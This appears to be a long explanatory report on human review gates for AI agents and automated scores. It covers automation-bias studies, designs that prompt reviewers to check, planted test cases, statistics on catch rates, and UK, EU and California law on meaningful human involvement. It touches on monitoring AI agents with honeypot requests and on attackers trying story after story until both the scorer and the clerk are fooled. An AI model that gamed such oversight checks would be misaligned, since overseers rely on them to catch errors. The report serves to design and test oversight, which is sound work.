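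The conclusion about modest effects seems well founded for the American courts that researchers have studied, but the conclusion about over-reliance is weaker. A judge may override 30% of recommendations and still follow most of the wrong ones, and the Dane County trial compared average outcomes without separating out the cases in which the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention one study, from Maryland, of sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount the mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say that they didn't search the literature exhaustively.

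### Near-total acceptance in Polish job centres

Clerks in Poland's public job centres almost never changed the software's decisions. From 2014, a clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a program, which assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could receive, and the third gave access to very little. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. By comparison, Allegheny's screeners, who needed a supervisor's approval to do so, departed from a mandatory label in 34% of cases.

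The Panoptykon Foundation suggested that clerks had too little time, feared trouble with their superiors if they contradicted the computer, and believed its result was objective. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately.

Clerks changed only 0.58% of the profiles, which doesn't by itself prove that they accepted the rest blindly. The official figure also would not include cases where a clerk altered an answer on the form to get a different profile. But if the program assigned only 5% of people to the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most about one mistake in nine. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis.

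### Working conditions compared

| | Child protection | Bail hearings | Polish job centres | The store's refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | minutes, and at least 15 in a quarter of Colorado cases | as little as one minute in some courts | one interview, with little time for second thoughts | eight minutes (assumed) |
| Information beyond the score | the report itself and the family's full records | police account, lawyers' statements | the conversation with the person | photographs, order record, account history |
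| Effort of an override | none, or a supervisor's approval for Allegheny's highest scores | none in Dane County | permitted, but clerks may have feared their superiors | depends on the form and the manager |
| Feedback on outcomes | investigators' findings, repeat reports | missed court dates and arrests of people released, nothing about those detained | hardly any | complaints from refused customers, little about undetected fraud |

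Officials who are short of time don't always defer to risk scores. Stevenson writes in an opinion article for The Hill that in many parts of the United States people lose their freedom after a one-minute hearing. Yet American judges often override scores, presumably because they have their own habits and opinions to rely on. Hurried officials may follow whatever they trust most, which for an experienced judge is her own impression and for a Polish clerk may have been the program.

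Review time still matters if the aim is to find the score's mistakes. In Colorado, the gains came from the long discussions. A 15-minute discussion by a team of five costs $37.50 at the store's rate of $30 an hour, compared with $4 for the single review assumed earlier. The store would not pay that to avoid wrongly refusing an honest customer, which costs it $20.

The hotline also handles far fewer cases than the store's scorer, which flags 218 requests a day. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) puts Allegheny's volume at 15,000 calls a year, or about 41 a day for the whole county.

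Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the software they overrode. The judges who did better were much less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the software tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

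A store clerk has the same choice of signals. An account history full of chargebacks is useful evidence, but an awkwardly written message may only mean that the customer is writing in a second language.

Allegheny's screeners needed approval for an override, and they obtained it for a third of the mandatory reports. Their supervisors evidently treated such requests as normal. Polish clerks formally had more freedom to override but did so far less often. How managers react to overrides may therefore matter more than the wording of the rule, although two offices in different countries with different tasks can't establish this.

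Officials in all four settings get one-sided feedback, but the direction differs. A judge hears about the defendant who commits a crime after release, but nobody can observe whether a detained person would have come to court. This gives judges a reason to be stricter than the score advises. A refund clerk has a reason to be lenient, because she seldom learns that she has paid a thief. The finding that judges don't over-rely on scores therefore gives the store little reassurance, since its clerks could distrust high scores and still accept low ones without checking.

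### How far the findings carry over to an agent gate

An approval gate for an AI agent is much like these offices. Cases arrive steadily, and a reviewer with limited time formally decides each one, with a score that summarises more records than she could read. The store can also let its clerks see the original records, as Allegheny's screeners could.

The main difference is that the hotline's screeners decided on every report, including those with the lowest scores, while the store's software releases low-scoring requests without review. Allegheny's screeners did best at noticing scores that were too low, which reviewers can't do if they never see low-scoring requests. Pennsylvania law partly avoids this problem for the hotline by requiring an investigation of certain reports, such as those of sexual abuse, whatever the score. The store could likewise have a person review every change to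 an account's email address.

Colorado's tool left the current report for the workers to assess, and Grimon and Mills think this division helped because the workers knew what they could add. An agent gate's scorer usually uses the same message, order and account history as the clerk. The store could restrict the scorer to the account history and leave the customer's story to the clerk. She might then be a better check on the requests she sees, but the scorer would be weaker on the thousands a day that nobody reads.

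The officials also encountered what they were looking for far more often than a refund clerk does. Nearly 30% of Dane County's defendants missed a court date. In Allegheny, 44% of the families investigators visited after the tool's introduction received services or already had an open case. Only about 8% of the store's flagged requests are harmful, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when those problems are rare.

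Families and defendants also do not normally design their cases to get low scores, but a thief who attacks the store can try one story after another until the scorer accepts it, and can choose one that will also convince the clerk. Independent mistakes by the scorer and the reviewer partly cancel out, as they seem to have done in Allegheny, but an attacker tries to make both fail on the same request.

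The clerk and the judge also make different kinds of judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the truth already exists, such as reading a cockpit gauge or diagnosing an illness, and distrust of software in forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Deciding a refund request is a diagnostic task, because the tank is already either cracked or intact. On this evidence, the clerk may be more inclined than a judge to follow a score. But unlike a judge predicting whether a defendant will return, she can check before deciding by asking for another photograph of the tank.

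## How can an organisation make the human check work, and test that it does?

The store's clerk can find out whether the tank is cracked, but a reassuring score or a long queue may keep her from checking. Researchers and companies have proposed half a dozen ways to get her to check, and most are cheap compared with a $5,000 loss. There is little evidence that they work, so the store also needs to measure whether its own clerks catch the scorer's mistakes.

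### Judging before the score appears

A clerk who enters "refuse" before seeing a low risk score can follow the score only by changing her answer. Entering an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a habitual decision to make a person think. Checklists in medicine and aviation work the same way.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The first design had workers answer before seeing the advice, then let them revise their answer. The second delayed the advice by 30 seconds, and the third showed it only on request. The table gives the pooled results of the three designs for picking the ingredient.

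| | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Answered correctly when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs recovered only part of the accuracy people lost when the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the advice was right (roughly 67% correct instead of 72%). The store would still benefit if the extra mistakes people caught were cases where the scorer had rated a thief safe. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a forced wait. People also found the forcing designs more complex. The improvement in choosing the whole replacement correctly came mainly from people who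 enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. In two experiments on legal judgements, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that verdicts given before wrong AI advice fitted the testimony better than verdicts given after it. Because the earlier verdicts were unaided, this doesn't show whether people keep a good first answer once they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Thinking Twice* (2026) let people try two brain teasers before they saw ChatGPT's reply, but the replies were always correct, so the study can't show whether trying first protects people against wrong ones.

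The explanation people see after giving their first answer also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw the advice and an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that an explanation is more persuasive when it addresses a person's own answer.

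The store could therefore hide the score until the clerk has recorded an answer, and then keep that answer. If it conflicts with the score, the request should go to a colleague instead of back to her with an argument for changing her mind. At 20 seconds for each of the 218 flagged requests, recording a first answer costs about $36 a day, which the store recovers if this prevents one extra $5,000 loss every four months. Hiding the score is only a partial remedy, however, because the clerk already knows that the scorer held the request.

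### Reasons for approvals as well as refusals

A form that requires an explanation only for refusals makes approving the easier choice, as Beck and colleagues' experiment suggested. Requiring a reason for approvals too removes that difference. It may also lead reviewers to check the evidence, since they have to cite some.

The evidence for that second benefit is indirect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some professional pilots accountable for how they flew with automated aids, and this had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

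When the same pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A clerk who writes "photo shows crack" could likewise be sincere but wrong. The form should have her attach the photograph she relied on, so that someone else can check what it shows.

Completing a checklist is quicker than writing a sentence, but it can make the work feel finished too soon. Liu and Gao saw something similar when they tested a language model on finding security flaws in 30 pairs of functions. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without help and 11 with notes from an analysis program, but only five or six when the notes were a checklist, because it called more functions safe after working through the items. The test was small and preliminary, and people may react differently.

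If each reason takes 30 seconds, the reasons cost the store about $55 a day. They are useful even if they don't make anyone more careful, because an investigator can later see what the clerk believed.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first answer

Two people who watch the same screen can miss the same things. In Skitka's NASA report, pairs of students caught no more of the automated aid's mistakes than students flying alone, a finding that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The follow-up, *Aircrews and automation bias*, tested professional aircrews in a cockpit and found that the bias persisted.

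These crew experiments tested shared monitoring, in which both students saw the same announcements on the same display, so a wrong instruction reached both of them. An independent second reviewer sees the order, the photographs and the account history, but not the score or the first clerk's answer, and the program compares the two decisions afterwards. The experiments didn't test how well independent review works, but they are a good reason not to show the second reviewer the first clerk's approval.

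Reviewing all 218 requests twice would cost another $872 a day, so it makes more sense to reserve the second review for account changes and requests where the first answer and the score disagree.

### Practice on scores known to be wrong

Skitka's crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students told that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told that they *must* check followed 3.31. Students told about the two typical errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference.

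None of this reduced the number of missed events, and neither training nor prompts had any effect on the professional crews. A talk about automation bias might stop some clerks from refusing an honest customer because of a high score. But the store loses far more when a clerk approves a thief with a low score, and the training didn't help with that kind of error.

Practice may work better than a talk. A clerk could decide 20 past requests, half of them with misleading scores, and then learn how each one ended. She would learn what this particular scorer misses. For example, it may use only data from today's session and so ignore a delivery address added two days ago. At eight minutes a case, a round costs $80 per clerk. The idea is untested here, and seeing wrong suggestions is not enough by itself. In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers behaved much the same after three wrong suggestions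 as after three right ones.

The effect of one round at hiring is also unlikely to last. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems that give direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and that people then missed even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can detect failures after repeated exposure. The store should therefore repeat the exercise after clerks have spent some months with a scorer that is usually right.

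### A shorter queue

A cap on the number of requests each clerk reviews prevents the decline that Turan simulated, but only if the store decides in advance what happens to requests above the cap. Otherwise, the clerks will hurry. The safest rule is to hold or refuse those requests, as with requests that nobody answers in time.

The store can also shorten the queue by having a person approve a narrow pattern once, such as sending a free replacement knob to the address on the original order. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls this a persistent trust grant. AWS advises tying each grant to a specific operation or resource, excluding high-risk operations or reconfirming them regularly, and never approving a whole type of action without limits. The clerk exercises her judgement when she makes the grant, so a mistake there affects every later request that fits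 the pattern.

The cost of review gives most companies another reason to do this. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the cost of running a bank's customer-service agent, and the language model's usage 20–25%. But a short queue doesn't guarantee attention. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

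### Telling reviewers how their cases ended

Clerks seldom hear about the thieves they approved, partly because the real account holder may not dispute the charge for months. The program can match each dispute to the approval and show the clerk the screen she saw at the time.

Clerks would have enough cases to learn from. A clerk who decides 60 flagged requests a day sees about five harmful ones and, at a 20% miss rate, approves one of them. If half of these mistakes are later discovered, she gets about ten examples a month.

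She also needs to hear whether her refusals were right, because hearing only about fraud will make her refuse too much. Refused refunds don't lead to disputes, so a colleague would have to investigate a random sample of refused requests, perhaps ten a week.

It is uncertain whether this improves decisions. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their main experiment, and one recalled that a reference to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants became more alert after a visible failure, but the effect had faded after a single correct task. Frequent feedback on individual cases therefore seems more promising than a quarterly report.

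### What researchers have tested with AI agents

The evidence so far comes mostly from studies using meal photographs, invented trials and simulated flights. Tests of these remedies on people who approve an agent's actions week after week are hard to find.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Strategies built around a plan led to fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. Interviews and comments suggested that people stepped in when they recognised that a moment needed their judgement.

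For a company whose agent does long tasks, this favours putting human effort into the plan and into marking the risky step clearly, over general appeals for vigilance. The refund agent's tasks are too short for a plan to matter much, so the lesson there is that a clerk with the power to refuse may still not notice when to use it.

### Overrides when the score is wrong

AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* advises companies to track the metrics that show when a checkpoint "has earned the right to be removed". An agreement rate is the wrong metric for this because it is 95% for both Anna and Ben, the clerks from the earlier example, although only Anna corrects the scorer's mistakes.

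What separates them is how often each overrides the score when it is wrong, compared with how often when it is right:

discrimination = override rate when the score is wrong − override rate when the score is right

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides when the score is wrong | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Overrides when the score is right | 0 of 95 (0%) | 5 of 95 (5%) |
| Discrimination | 100 points | −5 points |

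This difference is zero for a reviewer who always agrees with the trust score, and also for one who overrides it at random. Pan argues that no single formula can assess a checkpoint, and he is right that an organisation may keep a checkpoint for audit reasons even if it seldom changes anything. But the difference does measure whether the reviewer adds judgement to the score.

The store has to count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. Suppose the scorer makes five errors, four that would refuse honest customers and one that would pay a thief. A clerk who corrects the four refusals but misses the thief catches 80% of the errors, saving the store $80 but losing it $5,000. A colleague who corrects only the thief's request catches 20% of the errors and loses the store $80.

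Time spent and records opened are poor measures of whether the human check works. Dissanayake and colleagues logged clicks, cursor movements and gaze, and found that people could stay busy with generic checks that had no chance of exposing the defect. A reviewer who clicks nothing for a minute may be reading carefully.

Recording a first answer also helps with measurement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this procedure (first judgement, advice, final judgement) to calculate how much people rely on AI. Suppose a clerk's first answer was right and the score wrong in 40 cases, and she switched to the wrong answer in 12 of them, or 30%. If she also switched in 45 of the 60 cases where she was wrong and the score right, or 75%, she follows the score more often when it is right but still gives it too much weight.

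All of these measures depend on knowing when the score was wrong. Outcomes reveal some of those cases, but slowly, and some frauds are never discovered.

### Planted cases

Airports test screeners with cases whose answers are known. In threat image projection, software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that it was a test and removes the image so that she can inspect the actual bag. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. The airport can measure her catch rate without waiting for a real weapon, and she gets feedback within seconds.

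AWS also plants cases, but to test the agent. Its system adds artificial "honeypot" requests to a small share of live traffic and checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order. The store can test the clerk in the same way by placing an invented request in the clerk's queue. For example, the request might be to change an email address, with a score of 12 and a new delivery address in the account history. Anthropic ran a one-off test of this kind when it swapped a permission prompt for a dangerous command.

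A useful set of tests includes harmful requests with reassuring scores, because the reviewer is there to catch those scoring mistakes. It also includes harmless requests with alarming scores. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect result by refusing everything.

The program has to make sure that an approved test never triggers a real payment. It should also exclude test results from the agent's own record, as AWS does with its honeypots. Otherwise the clerk's correct refusals of invented requests would count as the agent's failures.

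### How many tests are enough?

If a clerk catches 17 of 20 planted harmful requests, her catch rate is 85%, but her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 64% and 95%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion. With n tests and a caught share of c,

range = [c + z²/2n ± z × √(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The uncertainty matters because, under the store's assumed costs, the clerk's miss rate determines the highest risk at which it is worth sending her a request with $5,000 at stake.

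| Harmful tests caught | Plausible catch rate | Highest risk worth sending to her |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64–95% | somewhere from 0.8% to 5.4% |
| 85 of 100 | 77–91% | somewhere from 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 170 of 200 | 79–89% | somewhere from 1.4% to 2.7% |

Twenty tests can reveal a very poor checker, such as a clerk who catches only three, but they can't rank colleagues. If two clerks were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 17 catches to 13 would still arise by chance more than one time in four.

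At two harmful tests a day, a clerk reaches 200 after 100 working days. Until then, the store should pool the results of all four clerks. This gives it 200 tests in five weeks, enough to compare one screen or training method with another.

### Checking what the gate released

Reviewers never see the harmful requests that the scorer rated safe, so override rates and planted cases in the review queue can't show how many there are. To estimate the number, the store has to have someone examine a sample of the 9,782 requests that the software releases each day.

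Purely random sampling is inefficient. If only two of those requests are harmful, a person who checks 100 a day will come across one about every seven weeks. The store can get more from the same effort by checking more requests just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 400 of the requests released each day score just below the threshold. A checker examines 50 of these a day and 10 of the other 9,382, which fills a working day and costs $240. After 20 days she has checked 1,000 of the 8,000 near-threshold requests and found three harmful ones. That suggests about 24 harmful requests among all 8,000, or 1.2 a day, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.5 a day.

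She has also checked 200 of the low-scoring requests and found none that were harmful, but this is weak evidence that harmful ones are rare. When n checks find no harmful item, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 1.5%, or some 140 harmful requests a day. The number of disputed charges will probably rule out a rate that high long before sampling does. The store can also send planted attacks through the scorer to learn how many known kinds it lets through. This test can't cover attacks nobody has thought of, which only the random sample or a customer's complaint can reveal.

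The checker should work without seeing the score and with more evidence than the scorer had. If she reads only the same message and history, she will tend to approve what the scorer approved. For an address change, she could write to the old mailbox to confirm the request.

### Do the tests use up attention?

Two harmful tests and one harmless one take 24 minutes of each clerk's day, which costs $12 and leaves less time for real customers. The tests should count towards the daily cap, because adding them to a full queue could cause the tiredness they are supposed to detect.

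In exchange, the clerk sees harmful requests more often. If one request in 200 in her queue is harmful, she might go three days without seeing one. With two harmful tests among her 60 requests, the share rises to about one in 26. This may counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. Airports have the same reason to value the images they insert. But the measured catch rate applies to a queue with tests in it, so the store can't assume that the rate will hold if it ends the tests to save money.

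### Do reviewers learn to spot them?

Clerks will recognise careless tests by signs such as an invented customer's tidy name, an account with no past orders, or a test arriving every morning at ten. They would then catch every test and learn nothing about real fraud. Better tests are based on frauds the store has suffered, with the names, amounts and products changed. They arrive at random times, and no clerk gets the same one twice.

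The store can check whether this is working by comparing the clerk's test results with later disputes. If she catches 95% of the test requests and meets about 100 real harmful requests a month, she should approve about five of the harmful ones. If account holders dispute 15 charges that she approved that month, either real fraud is harder to catch than the tests or she has learned to recognise the tests.

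Staff should know that tests take place, but not which requests are tests. The results shouldn't decide anyone's pay while the samples are small. Holding pilots accountable did not help them in the study by Mosier and colleagues, and a clerk who fears being caught out can easily protect herself by refusing anything that looks like a test. The planted harmless requests will reveal this, because her wrongful refusals will rise along with her catch rate.

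## When does the law treat the decision as the reviewer's own?

No special rule covers most approval gates for AI agents. When a developer approves a coding agent's command or a clerk releases a $180 refund, ordinary contract, consumer and data-protection law applies, but hardly any of it covers how the reviewer works. Special duties arise when the outcome seriously affects someone's job, credit, benefits or similar interests, or when the European Union's AI Act classes the system as high-risk. In many of those cases, the person affected has extra rights if software decided alone, and may keep those rights even if a reviewer approved the decision.

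### Which gates the rules reach

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* in March 2026. Under the draft, the special rules for automated decision-making (ADM) apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved.

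A fixed rule may not count as the system's decision. In the ICO's example, software accepts or rejects each payment card, but a human decided in advance which cards the business accepts. The household goods store's ban on refunds larger than the original payment is similar. A trust score is more likely to count as the system's decision, because the software evaluates personal information to judge the customer.

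The store's refusal of a refund is probably not significant enough. The ICO looks at effects on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, reputation and access to essential services. Refusing $180 for a coffee machine seldom has a serious effect on any of these, and the customer can still pursue her claim in court. The ICO says freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant. The store's decisions would be more likely to be significant if it closed customers' accounts and reported the customers to other shops as fraudsters. The ICO says a company that can't tell which people a decision will seriously affect should apply the safeguards to everyone.

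### When the score is already the decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

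The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit agency can fall under this ban even if it only supplies scores and the bank decides. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

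The CJEU held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. The agency calculated this probability automatically, and the effect on the woman was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the banks drew strongly on the score, producing it was itself an automated decision.

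The judges also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to determine whether German law provided a valid exception.

MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that a score's legal status now depends mainly on what lenders do with it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and a piece of evidence at another. The share of low scorers who are refused is only a rough guide to its status because, like an agreement rate, it can't separate careful staff from careless ones. The CJEU didn't have to separate them because it took the German court's finding as given.

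It is less clear how the ruling applies when a company calculates its own scores and its own staff decide. The broad reading of "decision" would cover that case too, but the gap in protection that worried the judges would not arise in the same way, because one company holds both the score and the explanation for it.

The CJEU ruled again on explanations in February 2025, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company wants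 to protect a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

A language model's comment on a score would not meet this standard unless it described the actual procedure. A bank that copied such a comment into a refusal letter could mislead the applicant.

### What makes human involvement meaningful in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new text treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. A trust score about a customer is usually profiling. Ministers can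 make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They mostly permit automated decisions if the company informs people and lets them comment, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

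The ICO's draft sets out what a human should do for the involvement to be meaningful. She should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every person, and the company should record how she was involved. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions remain automated. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person.

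The requirement to review every case conflicts with the purpose of an approval gate, which is to spare people from reading every case. Suppose a bank's gate approves loan applications with high scores, refuses those with very low scores and sends the rest to staff. Only the applicants in the middle get a human decision. The others receive solely automated decisions, however carefully staff review the middle group. The bank can do this in the UK if it provides the safeguards, but in the EU it also needs one of the exceptions. The GDPR gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that the ban covers, so refusing the riskiest cases unread may be unlawful for a lender even if it costs the store little.

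An automated decision remains automated if a person reviews it only after it takes effect. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes involvement, which happens during the decision, from intervention, where someone reviews a finished automated decision because the person affected asked. If software sends a refusal letter at noon and a clerk checks the file at two, the decision was automated, even if the clerk was thorough and would have corrected any mistake.

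In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but that the evidence often showed otherwise. In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. He is trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although he clicked the button himself. If he had weighed every candidate's answers, score and CV, the decisions would have been his.

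The ICO warned about this before the law changed. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), reviewers should have information that the system does not consider, because otherwise they tend to rely on its output. In recruitment, the software might count years of experience while a person assesses skills that don't appear on a form. Allegheny's screeners similarly did well when they could open the original records.

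### California's narrower test

California's rules cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about consumers in areas such as lending, education, employment and health care. Businesses must comply with these provisions from January 2027. The technology counts if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. According to the definition of involvement quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

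An earlier draft, which the California Privacy Protection Agency considered in March 2024 (CPPA 2024), went much further. It would have covered a score that the human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision, which even a careful reviewer could have done. Businesses objected that the definition could include spreadsheets and ordinary software, and Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025.

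Under the SCHUFA judgment, the question for a bank is therefore how strongly the outcome depends on the score, while under California's final rule it is whether a competent person analysed the score and could have decided otherwise, even if she nearly always agrees with it. California's rule is fairer to Anna, who checks everything and finds the score right, but it also makes it easier for a business to claim that a quick look was an analysis.

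If the reviewer doesn't meet the standard, the business must give consumers notice and access, and in many cases a way to opt out. According to the National Law Review, the notice it gives before using the technology must also describe the reviewer's role.

### The AI Act and the reviewer's abilities

The AI Act sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, but it doesn't determine whose decision the result is. Acting on its own doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. The classification depends mostly on the agent's use, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education and assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. The store's refund scorer would probably fall outside the credit category, but an agent that decided which customers may pay in instalments could fall within it.

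Under Article 14, the provider, the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that lets people oversee it. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article also covers interpreting the output correctly, disregarding or reversing it, and stopping the system.

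Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act sets no minimum review time, but a bank that lets a reviewer override a score and allows only thirty seconds to read the file would have trouble showing that it had provided this support.

*EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, lists ways these abilities can fail in practice. It counts an override as defective if using it requires escalation. That standard goes further than the Act's wording and may be too strict, since Allegheny's screeners often overrode the mandatory label even though they needed a supervisor's approval. The guide's advice to test explanations on the people who will do the overseeing is easier to accept.

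Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, since the bias also depends on how the deployer designs the work and on working conditions. A provider can put a warning in the manual but can't shorten the bank's review queue. They also argue that the duty is hard to enforce. Training about the bias did not reduce it among the professional aircrews in Skitka's research, so awareness may be a weak remedy even where a regulator can prove it.

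None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force in July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply to the listed uses, including credit and employment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a bank that relies on scores already has to comply with the SCHUFA judgment.

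Singapore has relied on guidance without legal force, so an applicant could not enforce it in court. Its framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones. It also advises them to check regularly that the oversight still works, which brings Singapore's guidance closer than the laws to addressing whether human review is effective. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that treat human oversight as one control among several and call for stronger controls for riskier uses of AI.

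### Two reviewers, one loan

For example, a bank might use an AI agent to collect loan documents. An applicant asks for €8,000 to replace her car. A credit agency scores her at 38 out of 100, where higher means more likely to repay, and the bank's guideline recommends refusing applicants who score below 45.

In one version, the file goes to Carl, who has 90 applications to finish that day. He reads "38, recommended: refuse" and clicks to confirm after 20 seconds. In the other, it goes to Dana, who spends 15 minutes on it. She finds that the score is low partly because of an unpaid phone bill, which belongs to a later tenant at the applicant's old address, so she disregards the bill. But the bank statements show that repayments on two other loans leave the applicant about €150 a month, and the new loan would cost €240 a month. Dana refuses and writes down why.

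The applicant gets the same answer from both reviewers, but her legal position differs.

| Rules | Carl clicks | Dana examines the file |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Probably automated; the bank needs an exception and must protect the applicant's rights | Probably a human decision by the bank, though the agency's score may still be a decision if low scorers are nearly always refused |
| UK | Automated; allowed if the applicant can obtain information, a human review and a chance to contest | Human, if Dana has the training and authority to approve the loan |
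| California | Automated; the applicant has rights to notice and access, and in many cases to opt out or appeal | Human, if Dana knows how to interpret the score |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The bank may have failed to give Carl adequate support | The same duties apply to the bank |

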